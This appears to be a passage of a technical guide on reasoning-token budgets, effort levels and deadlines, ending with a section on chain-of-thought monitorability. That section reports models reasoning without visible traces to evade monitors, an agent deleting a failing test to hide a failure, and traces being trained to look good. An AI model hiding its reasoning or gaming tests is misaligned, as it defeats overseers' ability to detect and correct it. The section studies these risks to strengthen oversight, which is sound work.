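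Raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens adds 5.8 points of accuracy. Only 31.0% of traces were still running at 2,048 tokens, and the other 69% use the same number of tokens under either limit. Dividing the full 6,144-token increase by the accuracy gain therefore gives about 106,000 tokens per extra right answer, which is far too high.

The share of traces still running at each limit bounds the average number of extra tokens used per question. The 5.8% still running at 8,192 tokens used all 6,144 extra tokens, so the average increase is at least 0.058 × 6,144 = 356 tokens. No more than 31.0% used any of the extra tokens, so the average increase is at most 0.310 × 6,144 = 1,905 tokens. The table gives these bounds for each increase in the limit.

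| Increase in the limit | Extra accuracy (points) | Traces still running at the lower limit | Extra tokens used per question | Tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 512 | 9.6 | 100% | 413–512 | 4,300–5,300 |
| 512 to 2,048 | 10.8 | 80.6% | 476–1,238 | 4,400–11,500 |
| 2,048 to 8,192 | 5.8 | 31.0% | 356–1,905 | 6,100–32,800 |
| 8,192 to 16,384 | −0.2 | 5.8% | 82–475 | no gain |

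At $10 per million tokens, the third increase costs between 6 and 33 cents per extra right answer. If a right answer is worth 50 cents more than a wrong one, 8,192 is the best of these limits. If it is worth 12 cents more, the increase to 2,048 pays for itself, but the bounds are too wide to tell whether the next increase does too. Recording how many tokens each trace uses would replace the bounds with an exact figure. The limit still matters for planning the longest delay a user might face.

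Raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens increased overall accuracy by 5.8 points. The whole gain came from the 31.0% of traces still running at 2,048 tokens, where accuracy rose from about 50% to about 69%. A reader can easily miss this gain by looking only at the traces that reach each limit, because those still running at 2,048 tokens were right 50.3% of the time when cut there, and those still running at 8,192 were right 51.7% of the time. These two figures cover different sets of questions, since the second group is much smaller and contains the questions that took the model longest.

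A profile applies to one model on one kind of question. Raising Qwen3-14B's limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens added 3.5 points on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, or seven more correct answers out of 198. Choosing the budget from the model's MMLU-Pro results would have lost those seven answers. GPT-OSS-120B reached 78.0% on MMLU-Pro by 2,048 tokens and gained only 0.4 points after that.

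### Telling the model its budget

A model given its token limit in advance could use a shorter method, as a contract algorithm does. Carlon and colleagues tested this by stating a limit in Qwen3-14B's prompt, with an instruction to use a suitable strategy. Its traces became 12–17% shorter, but the size of the stated limit had little effect. On GPQA-Diamond, the median trace was 3,741 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and 3,925 with a stated limit of 16,384. Only 1.9% of traces stayed within the 512-token limit. Accuracy at the same cut-off was mostly unchanged.

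The model encoded the budget at first: at the end of the prompt, a probe identified with about 94% accuracy which of four budgets had been announced. After 64 tokens of reasoning, the probe did no better than chance. The failure may therefore lie in keeping track of the budget while reasoning, although a probe can also miss information stored in another form.

An instruction to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly worked better than any numerical budget. On MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy at a 512-token cut-off from 59.7% to 63.5% and reduced the median trace from 1,083 tokens to 679. Some of the gain came from finishing sooner. But among pairs of runs in which neither had finished, the concise run was still 2.7 points more accurate, so the instruction also improved the unfinished reasoning. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was one point and uncertain. In a separate, less carefully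 controlled comparison, the same instruction lowered accuracy by about two points at 8,192 tokens, so it is better suited to tight limits and may reduce accuracy when the limit is loose.

### Effort settings

Most commercial products now offer effort levels in place of a token count. OpenAI describes its setting as guidance on how much the model should think. The values are "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max", and each model supports some of them. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists five levels for Claude, from "low" to "max". The default is "high" on most models and "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. At every level, Claude decides for each request whether to think at all, and "max" sets no limit on how long it thinks.

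AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, calls the effort level "soft guidance" but also states that Claude always thinks at "high". This doesn't match Anthropic's description, so token counts are worth checking on the service you use. According to the hosting company Tinfoil, the open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always reason and default to "max", so a buyer who never changes the setting pays for the most reasoning available.

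An effort level influences how long a model reasons but doesn't guarantee a maximum. Qwen's developers document a hard cap on reasoning. When the model reaches it, a sentence about limited time is added and the model has to answer. Someone who needs both a typical length and a firm maximum can combine an effort level with a cap.

#### Low effort wins early because it finishes

Carlon and colleagues also compared effort levels on GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which offer only low, medium and high. They let the model finish reasoning about a question at low or medium effort, cut off its high-effort reasoning on the same question at the same number of tokens, and forced an answer from both. The completed lower-effort reasoning was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. The largest gap was on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-OSS-120B scored 75.5% with completed low-effort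 reasoning and 49.2% with high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length.

This comparison favours lower effort because the cut-off falls where the lower-effort run finishes with an answer, when the high-effort run may be halfway through a derivation. A fixed cut-off at 512 tokens removes that advantage and allows a breakdown by which runs had finished. Lower effort was still ahead, by 2.8 to 19.0 points. Questions on which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed between 3.4 and 15.8 points of the difference, and questions on which neither had finished contributed between −1.0 and 3.2. Token for token, low-effort reasoning therefore seems only slightly better, if at all, and its main advantage is that it finishes sooner.

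With a larger reasoning budget, higher effort catches up with lower effort in accuracy. The table shows GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on 490 competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH-2, with one run per problem at each effort level.

| Cut-off (tokens) | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39.0% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| 1,024 | 50.4% | 39.6% | 30.6% |
| 2,048 | 59.0% | 53.9% | 41.0% |
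| 4,096 | 60.6% | 65.5% | 52.7% |

Low effort works best up to a limit of 2,048 tokens, but medium effort is ahead by 4,096. Completed traces scored 61.2% at low effort and 70.6% at medium. High effort is last throughout, though it gained 11.7 points in the final doubling and was still improving. Carlon and colleagues found that high effort could be the most accurate of the three on the multiple-choice questions when allowed to finish. The effort level and token limit need to be chosen together, because high effort with a tight limit spends tokens on long reasoning that is cut off before it reaches a conclusion.

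Another common plan is to run every question at low effort and repeat only the doubtful ones at higher effort. The answer's probability is a poor way to find them, because finishing its reasoning makes the model assign its answer a much higher probability, even when the answer is wrong. When completed lower-effort reasoning led to a wrong answer, the model gave the right option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 80–100% of cases. When high-effort reasoning was cut off at the same length, this happened in 0.3–25% of cases.

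More effort can also fail to improve decisions. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) gave 1,200 simulated decisions about laboratory samples to Claude Haiku 5.5. Thinking at low effort reduced the average loss from bad decisions by 79% compared with answering directly. Medium and high effort brought no detectable further improvement, though high effort cost 36% more per decision than low.

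### Training a model to answer at any cut-off

Models give poor answers when their reasoning is cut short, partly because standard training rewards only the final answer. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnytimeReasoner, a training method that also rewards the answers a model can give partway through its reasoning.

The model writes eight traces for each mathematics problem, up to 8,000 tokens each. The software cuts every trace at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and has the model write four short answers from each prefix. The share of right answers is the reward r at that cut. If Pⱼ is the weight given to the jth cut-off, training maximises the average of

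P₁r₁ + P₂r₂ + P₃r₃ + P₄r₄

With equal weights, this is roughly the area under the performance profile, so a model scores better if it reaches the right answer sooner or more often.

The method also changes which text gets credit. Suppose the forced answers are wrong at 2,000 tokens and right at the three later cuts. Text written before the 4,000-token cut gets credit for three right answers, text in the next block for two, and text in the last block for one. The method then subtracts a baseline that depends partly on the results at earlier cuts. Redundant paragraphs after a right answer therefore get little credit, whereas training with one overall score reinforces them.

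Qi and colleagues train the reasoning and the short answers with separate weights. They always train the answers equally at every cut-off, because a model rarely trained on truncated reasoning won't learn to extract the best answer from it.

Qi and colleagues tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about 40,000 training problems. It was more accurate than the standard method at every thinking budget tested and took less than 10% more training time. Equal weights worked best at small budgets. But a version that rewarded only the 8,000-token answer also beat the standard method at every budget, so much of the improvement came from training the answers separately and from the better baseline. Qi and colleagues also show that if a model always extracts the best answer from its reasoning, its average accuracy over the cut-offs can't exceed its final accuracy. They infer that raising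 the average should raise final accuracy, but raising a lower bound doesn't guarantee this. The experiments are stronger evidence, though they cover only one small model on mathematics.

### Dividing a budget between questions

When several questions share a token budget, each token should go to the question where it adds most. Suppose a model has 3,000 tokens for three questions of equal value, and each successive thousand tokens used on a question raises the chance of a right answer by the amount in the table.

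| Tokens | Easy question | Medium question | Very hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Second 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Third 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

An equal split adds 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.36 right answers. Giving 2,000 tokens to the medium question and 1,000 to the easy one adds 0.55. This second split gives the very hard question nothing, so a rule that gives more tokens to harder questions would do badly here. If the questions are worth different amounts, the comparison should weight each gain by the question's value.

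Applying the same cutoff to every question gives the same division without comparing the questions directly. If reasoning stops when another thousand tokens would raise the chance of a right answer by less than 0.095, the medium question gets 2,000 tokens, the easy one 1,000, and the very hard one none. The cutoff can be raised or lowered until total use fits the budget. As with a single question, this works only when each additional thousand tokens helps less than the one before.

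#### Models left to divide it themselves

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models make this division sensibly. They built 50 exams each of 5, 10 and 20 mathematics questions. The model saw all the questions and their point values at once and could work in any order, with the goal of maximising its total score within one token budget for the whole exam. The researchers used the question labels in the trace to estimate how many tokens went to each question. They counted a question as worked on if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or came back to it.

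In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. The correlations are averages over seven models. The share of questions worked on covers the five models the researchers ran themselves.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of tokens with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Correlation of tokens with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
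| Correlation of tokens with points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Share of questions worked on | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Score compared with an equal split (points) | +2.6 | −0.4 | −5.0 |

The models mostly worked through the questions from the top until they ran out of tokens, and the point values of the questions made almost no difference. This was also true of the two strongest models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, and Flash worked on only 23% of the questions in the longest exams. When the easy questions carried the most points, putting the hard ones first lowered these two models' scores by 16 to 19 points on average, because they still worked roughly in order.

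To judge whether the models had picked the right questions, Fan and colleagues gave each model every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They then ranked the questions by points per token used, giving zero points for wrong answers. In 10-question exams with random points, the questions a model worked on overlapped with the top of this ranking by 59%, the same as chance. They overlapped with the earliest questions in the exam by 76%. About 32% of tokens went to questions the model had answered wrong when given them separately.

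That last figure somewhat overstates the waste, because a single failed attempt doesn't prove that a question is beyond the model, and the result isn't available to the model beforehand. The lack of response to points is harder to excuse, since the prompt listed them.

Asking the models to plan their use of the budget raised the share of questions they worked on in the longest exams from 40% to 54%. It didn't make them favour questions worth more points, as the correlation between the tokens used on a question and its points fell from 0.16 to 0.08 for the same five models.

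All seven models did worse on 20-question exams than when each question had its own equal share of the tokens. Some of that loss may come from putting 20 problems in one prompt, which can confuse a model however it budgets its tokens. In either case, the remedy for a large batch is to send the questions separately and let software set the token limits, using measured profiles or a learned forecast of what more reasoning would achieve.

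A separate controller can also help within one long task. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had a controller list possible next steps, weigh each against the remaining budget, and assign the chosen work to other model calls. With GPT-5.5 on a test of rebuilding computer programs, this method scored 71.5%, while an agent that chose each step in a single call scored 63.7%. Both were allowed the same number of calls, counting the controller's, but not necessarily the same number of tokens. At small budgets, the controller's overhead could outweigh its benefit.

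### Deadlines

When there is a deadline, a late answer may be worth nothing. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) proposes scoring systems by on-time quality, which is an answer's quality if it arrives by the deadline and zero otherwise. Many systems take a default action when the deadline passes. In the laboratories that Barazandeh and colleagues simulate, the system rejects the sample if no answer has arrived. An answer of "reject" therefore adds nothing, however quickly it arrives, because an answer's value is how much it improves on the default.

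Multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer can overestimate the value a model delivers, because the late answers may be the most valuable ones. Barazandeh and colleagues give a small example in which half of a model's answers arrive on time. The model is slowest on the cases where its answer helps most, so on-time answers gain 0.05 over the fallback and late ones gain 0.35, for an average of 0.2. The estimate is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But the system can use only the on-time answers, which deliver 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the estimate.

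If t is the share of answers that arrive on time, and every answer is valid, the estimate is too high by

t × (1 − t) × (average late gain − average on-time gain)

In the example, the error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.075. It would be zero if all the answers were on time, if none were, or if late and on-time answers were equally valuable.

#### Late answers worth five times as much

To measure the error, Barazandeh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 make each of 1,200 new accept-or-reject decisions twice, once directly and once with low-effort thinking. They recorded when each answer arrived, then worked out which ones would have met a 2.1-second deadline. About 96% of the direct answers would have met it, but only 45% of the thinking answers. The thinking answers that missed the deadline gained 0.251 on average, about five times the 0.051 gained by those that met it.

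Multiplying the averages for the thinking answers predicts a gain of 0.073 per decision, but the actual gain was 0.023. Comparing only similar decisions with each other lowered the prediction to 0.047, still twice the actual gain. Direct answers gained about 0.048 per decision, so thinking gained less than half as much at this deadline, even though its answers were better on average.

The reason is that, according to the token counts, 96% of the answers that arrived on time with thinking enabled contained no thinking. Haiku had classified those questions as not needing any. The deadline therefore mostly kept answers without reasoning and discarded those with it. Harder decisions may have both taken longer and offered more to gain, so the study doesn't show how much of the extra value came from the thinking itself.

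In a repeat with 300 new decisions, late thinking answers were again worth more (0.206 against 0.066). This time thinking delivered slightly more than direct answers, though the difference could have been due to chance. The error also depends on the fallback. If the system had accepted the sample whenever an answer was late, the same multiplication would have understated thinking's advantage at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds. A wrong estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. In a comparison of four models, choosing a configuration by one method or the other gave different results in only 4 of 42 cases.

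In that comparison, the best choice also depended on the deadline. Claude Opus 5.5 made excellent decisions, worth 0.454 each if all its answers counted, but only 0.047 if answers had to arrive within 2.1 seconds. Claude Sonnet 5.5, answering without thinking first, scored 0.284 at that deadline. For deadlines of 4 seconds or more, a faster and more expensive version of Opus was best.

#### Turn the deadline into a token limit

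The clock should start when the information becomes available, which may be well before the model receives the request. In one of Barazandeh and colleagues' tests, preparing and spacing out requests took a median of 4.6 seconds. That delay alone made nearly every answer miss a 2.1-second deadline, with or without thinking.

If the first token appears t₀ seconds after the clock starts, and the model then writes r tokens per second, an answer can meet a deadline of s seconds only if its length is at most about

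r × (s − t₀)

Both r and t₀ depend on how busy the server is. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor with a 45-second deadline. With 8 simultaneous requests, the first token took about 2.1 seconds and the model then wrote 35.8 tokens per second, enough for roughly 1,500 tokens before the deadline. With 56 requests, the first token took 10 seconds and the speed fell to 17.4 tokens per second, enough for about 600. A typical thinking answer needed more than twice that. The share of answers that arrived on time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The server's total output tripled, so an operator watching only that figure would have seen an improvement.

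The formula uses average speeds and somewhat overestimates how many answers will be on time. It predicted that 11% would be on time under the heavy load. A limit based on it should therefore leave a margin, and the measurements should come from a server as busy as the real one will be.

Another option is to request a direct answer and a thinking answer at the same time, and use the thinking answer if it arrives before the deadline. Barazandeh and colleagues replayed recorded answers at five deadlines and found that this gained 0.0077 per decision over whichever single mode was better at each deadline, but cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live trial with deadlines of 2.1 and 4 seconds was inconclusive. The approach makes most sense where missing a deadline has serious consequences and tokens are cheap.

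## Judge what late reasoning is worth to an overseer

An overseer reads a trace to learn how the model reached its answer and what it was trying to do. Late reasoning is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the model could already give that answer before writing the reasoning. The reasoning can still be good evidence of what the model was trying to do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reasoning traces are useful evidence because the same action can have an innocent or a worrying explanation. If a coding agent deletes a failing test, its action log doesn't show whether it thought the test was obsolete or wanted to hide the failure.

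Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that when models reason in human language, overseers have a rare opportunity to look for intent to misbehave. They accept that reading reasoning traces, like every other method of oversight, will miss some misbehaviour, and recommend doing it alongside other safeguards. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

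### What changes when the answer came first

Suppose a model reviewing a contract would answer "approve" if its reasoning were cut off anywhere before it discusses clause 14, and "reject" if it were cut off anywhere after. The discussion of clause 14 is then a good candidate for the reason. If the model would have answered "reject" before writing anything, clause 14 may still be the reason, since the model had already read the contract. But it may also be an argument the model found afterwards, and an overseer can't tell which from the trace alone.

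*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* tested whether late text contributes to answers by replacing the text of steps where the internal reading had stopped changing. Accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Such text is therefore a poor account of how the model got its answer, though the test did not measure what else a reader might learn from it.

Late text can reveal a model's aim. If the coding agent decides on a fix in its first line and writes 500 tokens later that the reviewer is unlikely to open the second file, that remark matters however early the agent decided. Late text can also reveal a doubt, such as a missing test result, or the standard the model uses to check itself. In the medical trace described at the start, GPT-oss-20B picked its answer before stating how long the disorder lasts. A doctor can check that duration against a textbook,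 whether or not it influenced the answer.

### Why a clean trace is weaker evidence

Boppana and colleagues compare reading a reasoning trace to having a conversation in which only the listener cooperates. The reader assumes the text is meant to inform, but training mostly rewards the model for correct answers. An incriminating remark in the trace is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one.

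Suppose a model misbehaves in 200 of 10,000 runs, and a monitor that reads the traces flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 258 runs, of which 160 (62%) are real cases. Among the runs it passes, 0.4% contain misbehaviour. If the model's traces become less revealing and the monitor catches only 40% of the misbehaving runs, 45% of the flagged runs are still real cases, but 1.2% of the passed runs now contain misbehaviour. Someone who looked only at the flagged runs might not notice that misbehaviour had become three times as common among the runs that passed.

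Training can also reward a model for writing traces that look good. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders in some training runs for recent OpenAI models could see the traces of the models they scored, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake. Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, but an overseer should still ask whether a model's traces ever affected its reward.

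### Models can do more without writing it down

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a written trace, and how far it can control what its trace shows (controllability). The study varied pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of model-generated training data. Better pretraining, measured by how well the base model predicts text, improved unwritten reasoning, as did some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

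In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning traces, and that this control fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. The later study is less reassuring, because it shows that overseers can't rely on models having so little control after every kind of training.

Forcing an answer before the model has written any reasoning tests its ability to reason without a trace. As pretraining improves, more traces on any fixed set of questions should therefore settle before the first word. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, finds a strong correlation between how well base models predict text and what the finished models can do without a trace. The change may be recent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's published figures as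 showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a huge leap to GPT-6.2.

Reports on GPT-6 Astra fit this trend. According to OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers also say Astra reasons less in visible text. Korbak and his co-authors, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, asked developers in their paper to report changes of this kind.

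AISI sees the same trend when it tests models before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. Earlier, in May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, says that some of the properties it tracks are weakening faster than expected.

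These results mostly concern whether models can reach answers without a trace, rather than how often they do. A model that can add three-digit numbers unaided may still write out the steps and use them, as GPT-OSS-20B did when its written numbers were consistent. On tasks too hard to do without writing, the trace should stay informative for longer.

### What early exit removes

When software stops a model's reasoning early, the text before the stop is the same as it would have been, because the model is unchanged. The overseer loses mostly rechecking and repetition, along with any aim, doubt or standard the model would have mentioned later. Boppana and colleagues used their probe to stop reasoning early and saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The larger saving was on the easier questions, where the trace was least informative about how the model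 got its answer. But an outside reader also took longest to match the probe on those questions, so the shortened trace may end before it gives any argument for the answer.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how early exit by software changes what a monitor catches. A team could measure this with little extra work, because each full trace already contains the shortened one. They would run the monitor on the full trace, then on the part before the exit, and compare the results for known cases of misbehaviour where both versions lead to the same action.

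That comparison would also show how much it costs to catch each extra case by keeping late reasoning. On Lorup's broader mix of questions, late reasoning cost about $70,000 per million questions at $10 per million tokens. If keeping it let a monitor catch one more serious case per 100,000 questions, each extra case would cost about $7,000. Letting a random 5% of runs finish would cost about $3,500 per million questions and would show what the team was losing by stopping the others early.

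OpenAI's evaluations suggest that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. They also suggest that a smaller model at high effort can match a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor, though this takes more computation.

### Whether training for short reasoning hides decisions

Training a model to write less could change what it writes throughout the trace. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI has promised not to optimise its frontier models' traces directly, because doing so, for example to make them shorter, could stop them from reflecting the real reasoning.

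In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters to reason more briefly. They used a hard cap on length, a target length in the prompt, or a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem, and tested 15 combinations of model and setting.

Their first test asks whether a trace helps other models predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a is the predictors' accuracy, the score is

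(a with trace − a without trace) / (1 − a without trace)

If the trace raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it adds 9 of the 30 percentage points needed to reach 100%, so its score is 30%. The score doesn't depend on when the model settled on its answer, so a post-hoc trace can score well if it names the factors the model actually uses.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. With a target length, Olmo3-7B's traces became about 70% shorter and its score fell from 38.4% to about 21%. But Qwen3-8B's score rose from 29.8% to 33.1% with traces 65% shorter, so brevity alone doesn't explain the losses. Scores fell mainly because the trained models answered the same question less consistently. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. In one setting after training, it also predicted diabetes in about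 half of its answers for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still named prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed that factor reliably.

Even before any training, seeing the trace made the predictors 2–3 points less accurate when the similar case led the model to a different answer. The trace contained reasons for the first answer but too little about what would have changed it, which is often what an overseer most needs to know.

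The second test adds a hint to the question and asks whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the hint changed the answer. Its score, from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, combines how well the monitor catches real influence with how well it avoids false alarms. When the hint was the user's own opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version. When the hint was a misleading remark in a medical question, the losses were usually 0.1 or less, but at the shortest target length all three models lost more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B falling from 0.87 to 0.62.

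Heavy compression can move part of a decision out of the text. With Qwen3-8B at the shortest target, the monitor judged that the model ignored the hint in its trace in 40% of responses, up from 6% originally, and instead gave a clinical argument for the hinted answer. The size of the loss depended on how much training had shortened the traces relative to the original model's. Absolute length predicted it poorly, so no fixed number of tokens is safe for every model. Earlier evidence is mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite one study that found no consistent effect of a length penalty and another that found harm in toy tasks.

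In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) compressed the reasoning of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. A language model rated how complete and understandable the traces were on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rating on GPQA-Diamond fell from 3.794 to 3.480.

They also sampled continuations from longer and longer prefixes to test whether the text affected the answer. Before compression, 41.9% of traces contained at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. After compression, 37.4% did, a difference within the margin of error, although the average trace had shrunk from 71 sentences to 24. If compression had removed only text with no effect, influential passages should have become a larger share of what was left. Their share went from 29.0% to 26.4%, again within the margin of error, so compression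 probably removed some influential passages along with text that had no effect.

Further training can repair some of the damage. Anwar and colleagues reward a trace when the model's output is more probable after that trace than after the model's other traces for the same question. A model that would give the same output after any trace gets no reward, so the method favours reasoning that the output depends on. On GPQA, this training recovered 56% of the lost rating and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens.

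### A procedure for reviewing a trace

1. Check the answer directly if you can. A reviewer who can run the program or redo the sum doesn't need the trace to judge whether the answer is right.
2. Read the whole trace for aims, doubts and missing information, and follow up anything worrying wherever it appears. Don't discount an admission because it came late.
3. Find out how the trace was produced. Give a clean trace less weight if software stopped it early, if training greatly shortened the model's reasoning, or if graders could read its traces during training.
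4. If you need to know how the model reached its answer, ask for several forced answers from the empty prefix and from a few later points. Where the answer changes, read the text just before the change most closely, and let the model continue from both sides of it to confirm that the passage matters.
5. If the answer never changes, treat the stated reasons as arguments to be verified. To find out whether the model relies on one of them, change that fact in the input and run the model again. If the answer stays the same and a new reason appears, suspect rationalization.
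6. Ask for a probe reading when the stakes are high and the text reveals little. In Anwar and colleagues' tests on unsafe requests, a probe predicted from partial traces whether the response would be safe better than either of two monitors reading the text. On one benchmark its balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, was 71%, against 61% and 64% for the monitors. Use a probe only if someone has tested it on similar tasks.
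7. For actions that could do serious harm, require evidence from outside the trace, such as logs, permissions or a second person's approval.

Steps 4 and 6 usually need the provider's cooperation or a model with downloadable weights. A forced answer shows only what answer the model could give at that point. A probe shows that the activations contain information about an outcome someone chose to label in advance. Neither method can show why the model favours an answer or rule out an aim that nobody tested for.
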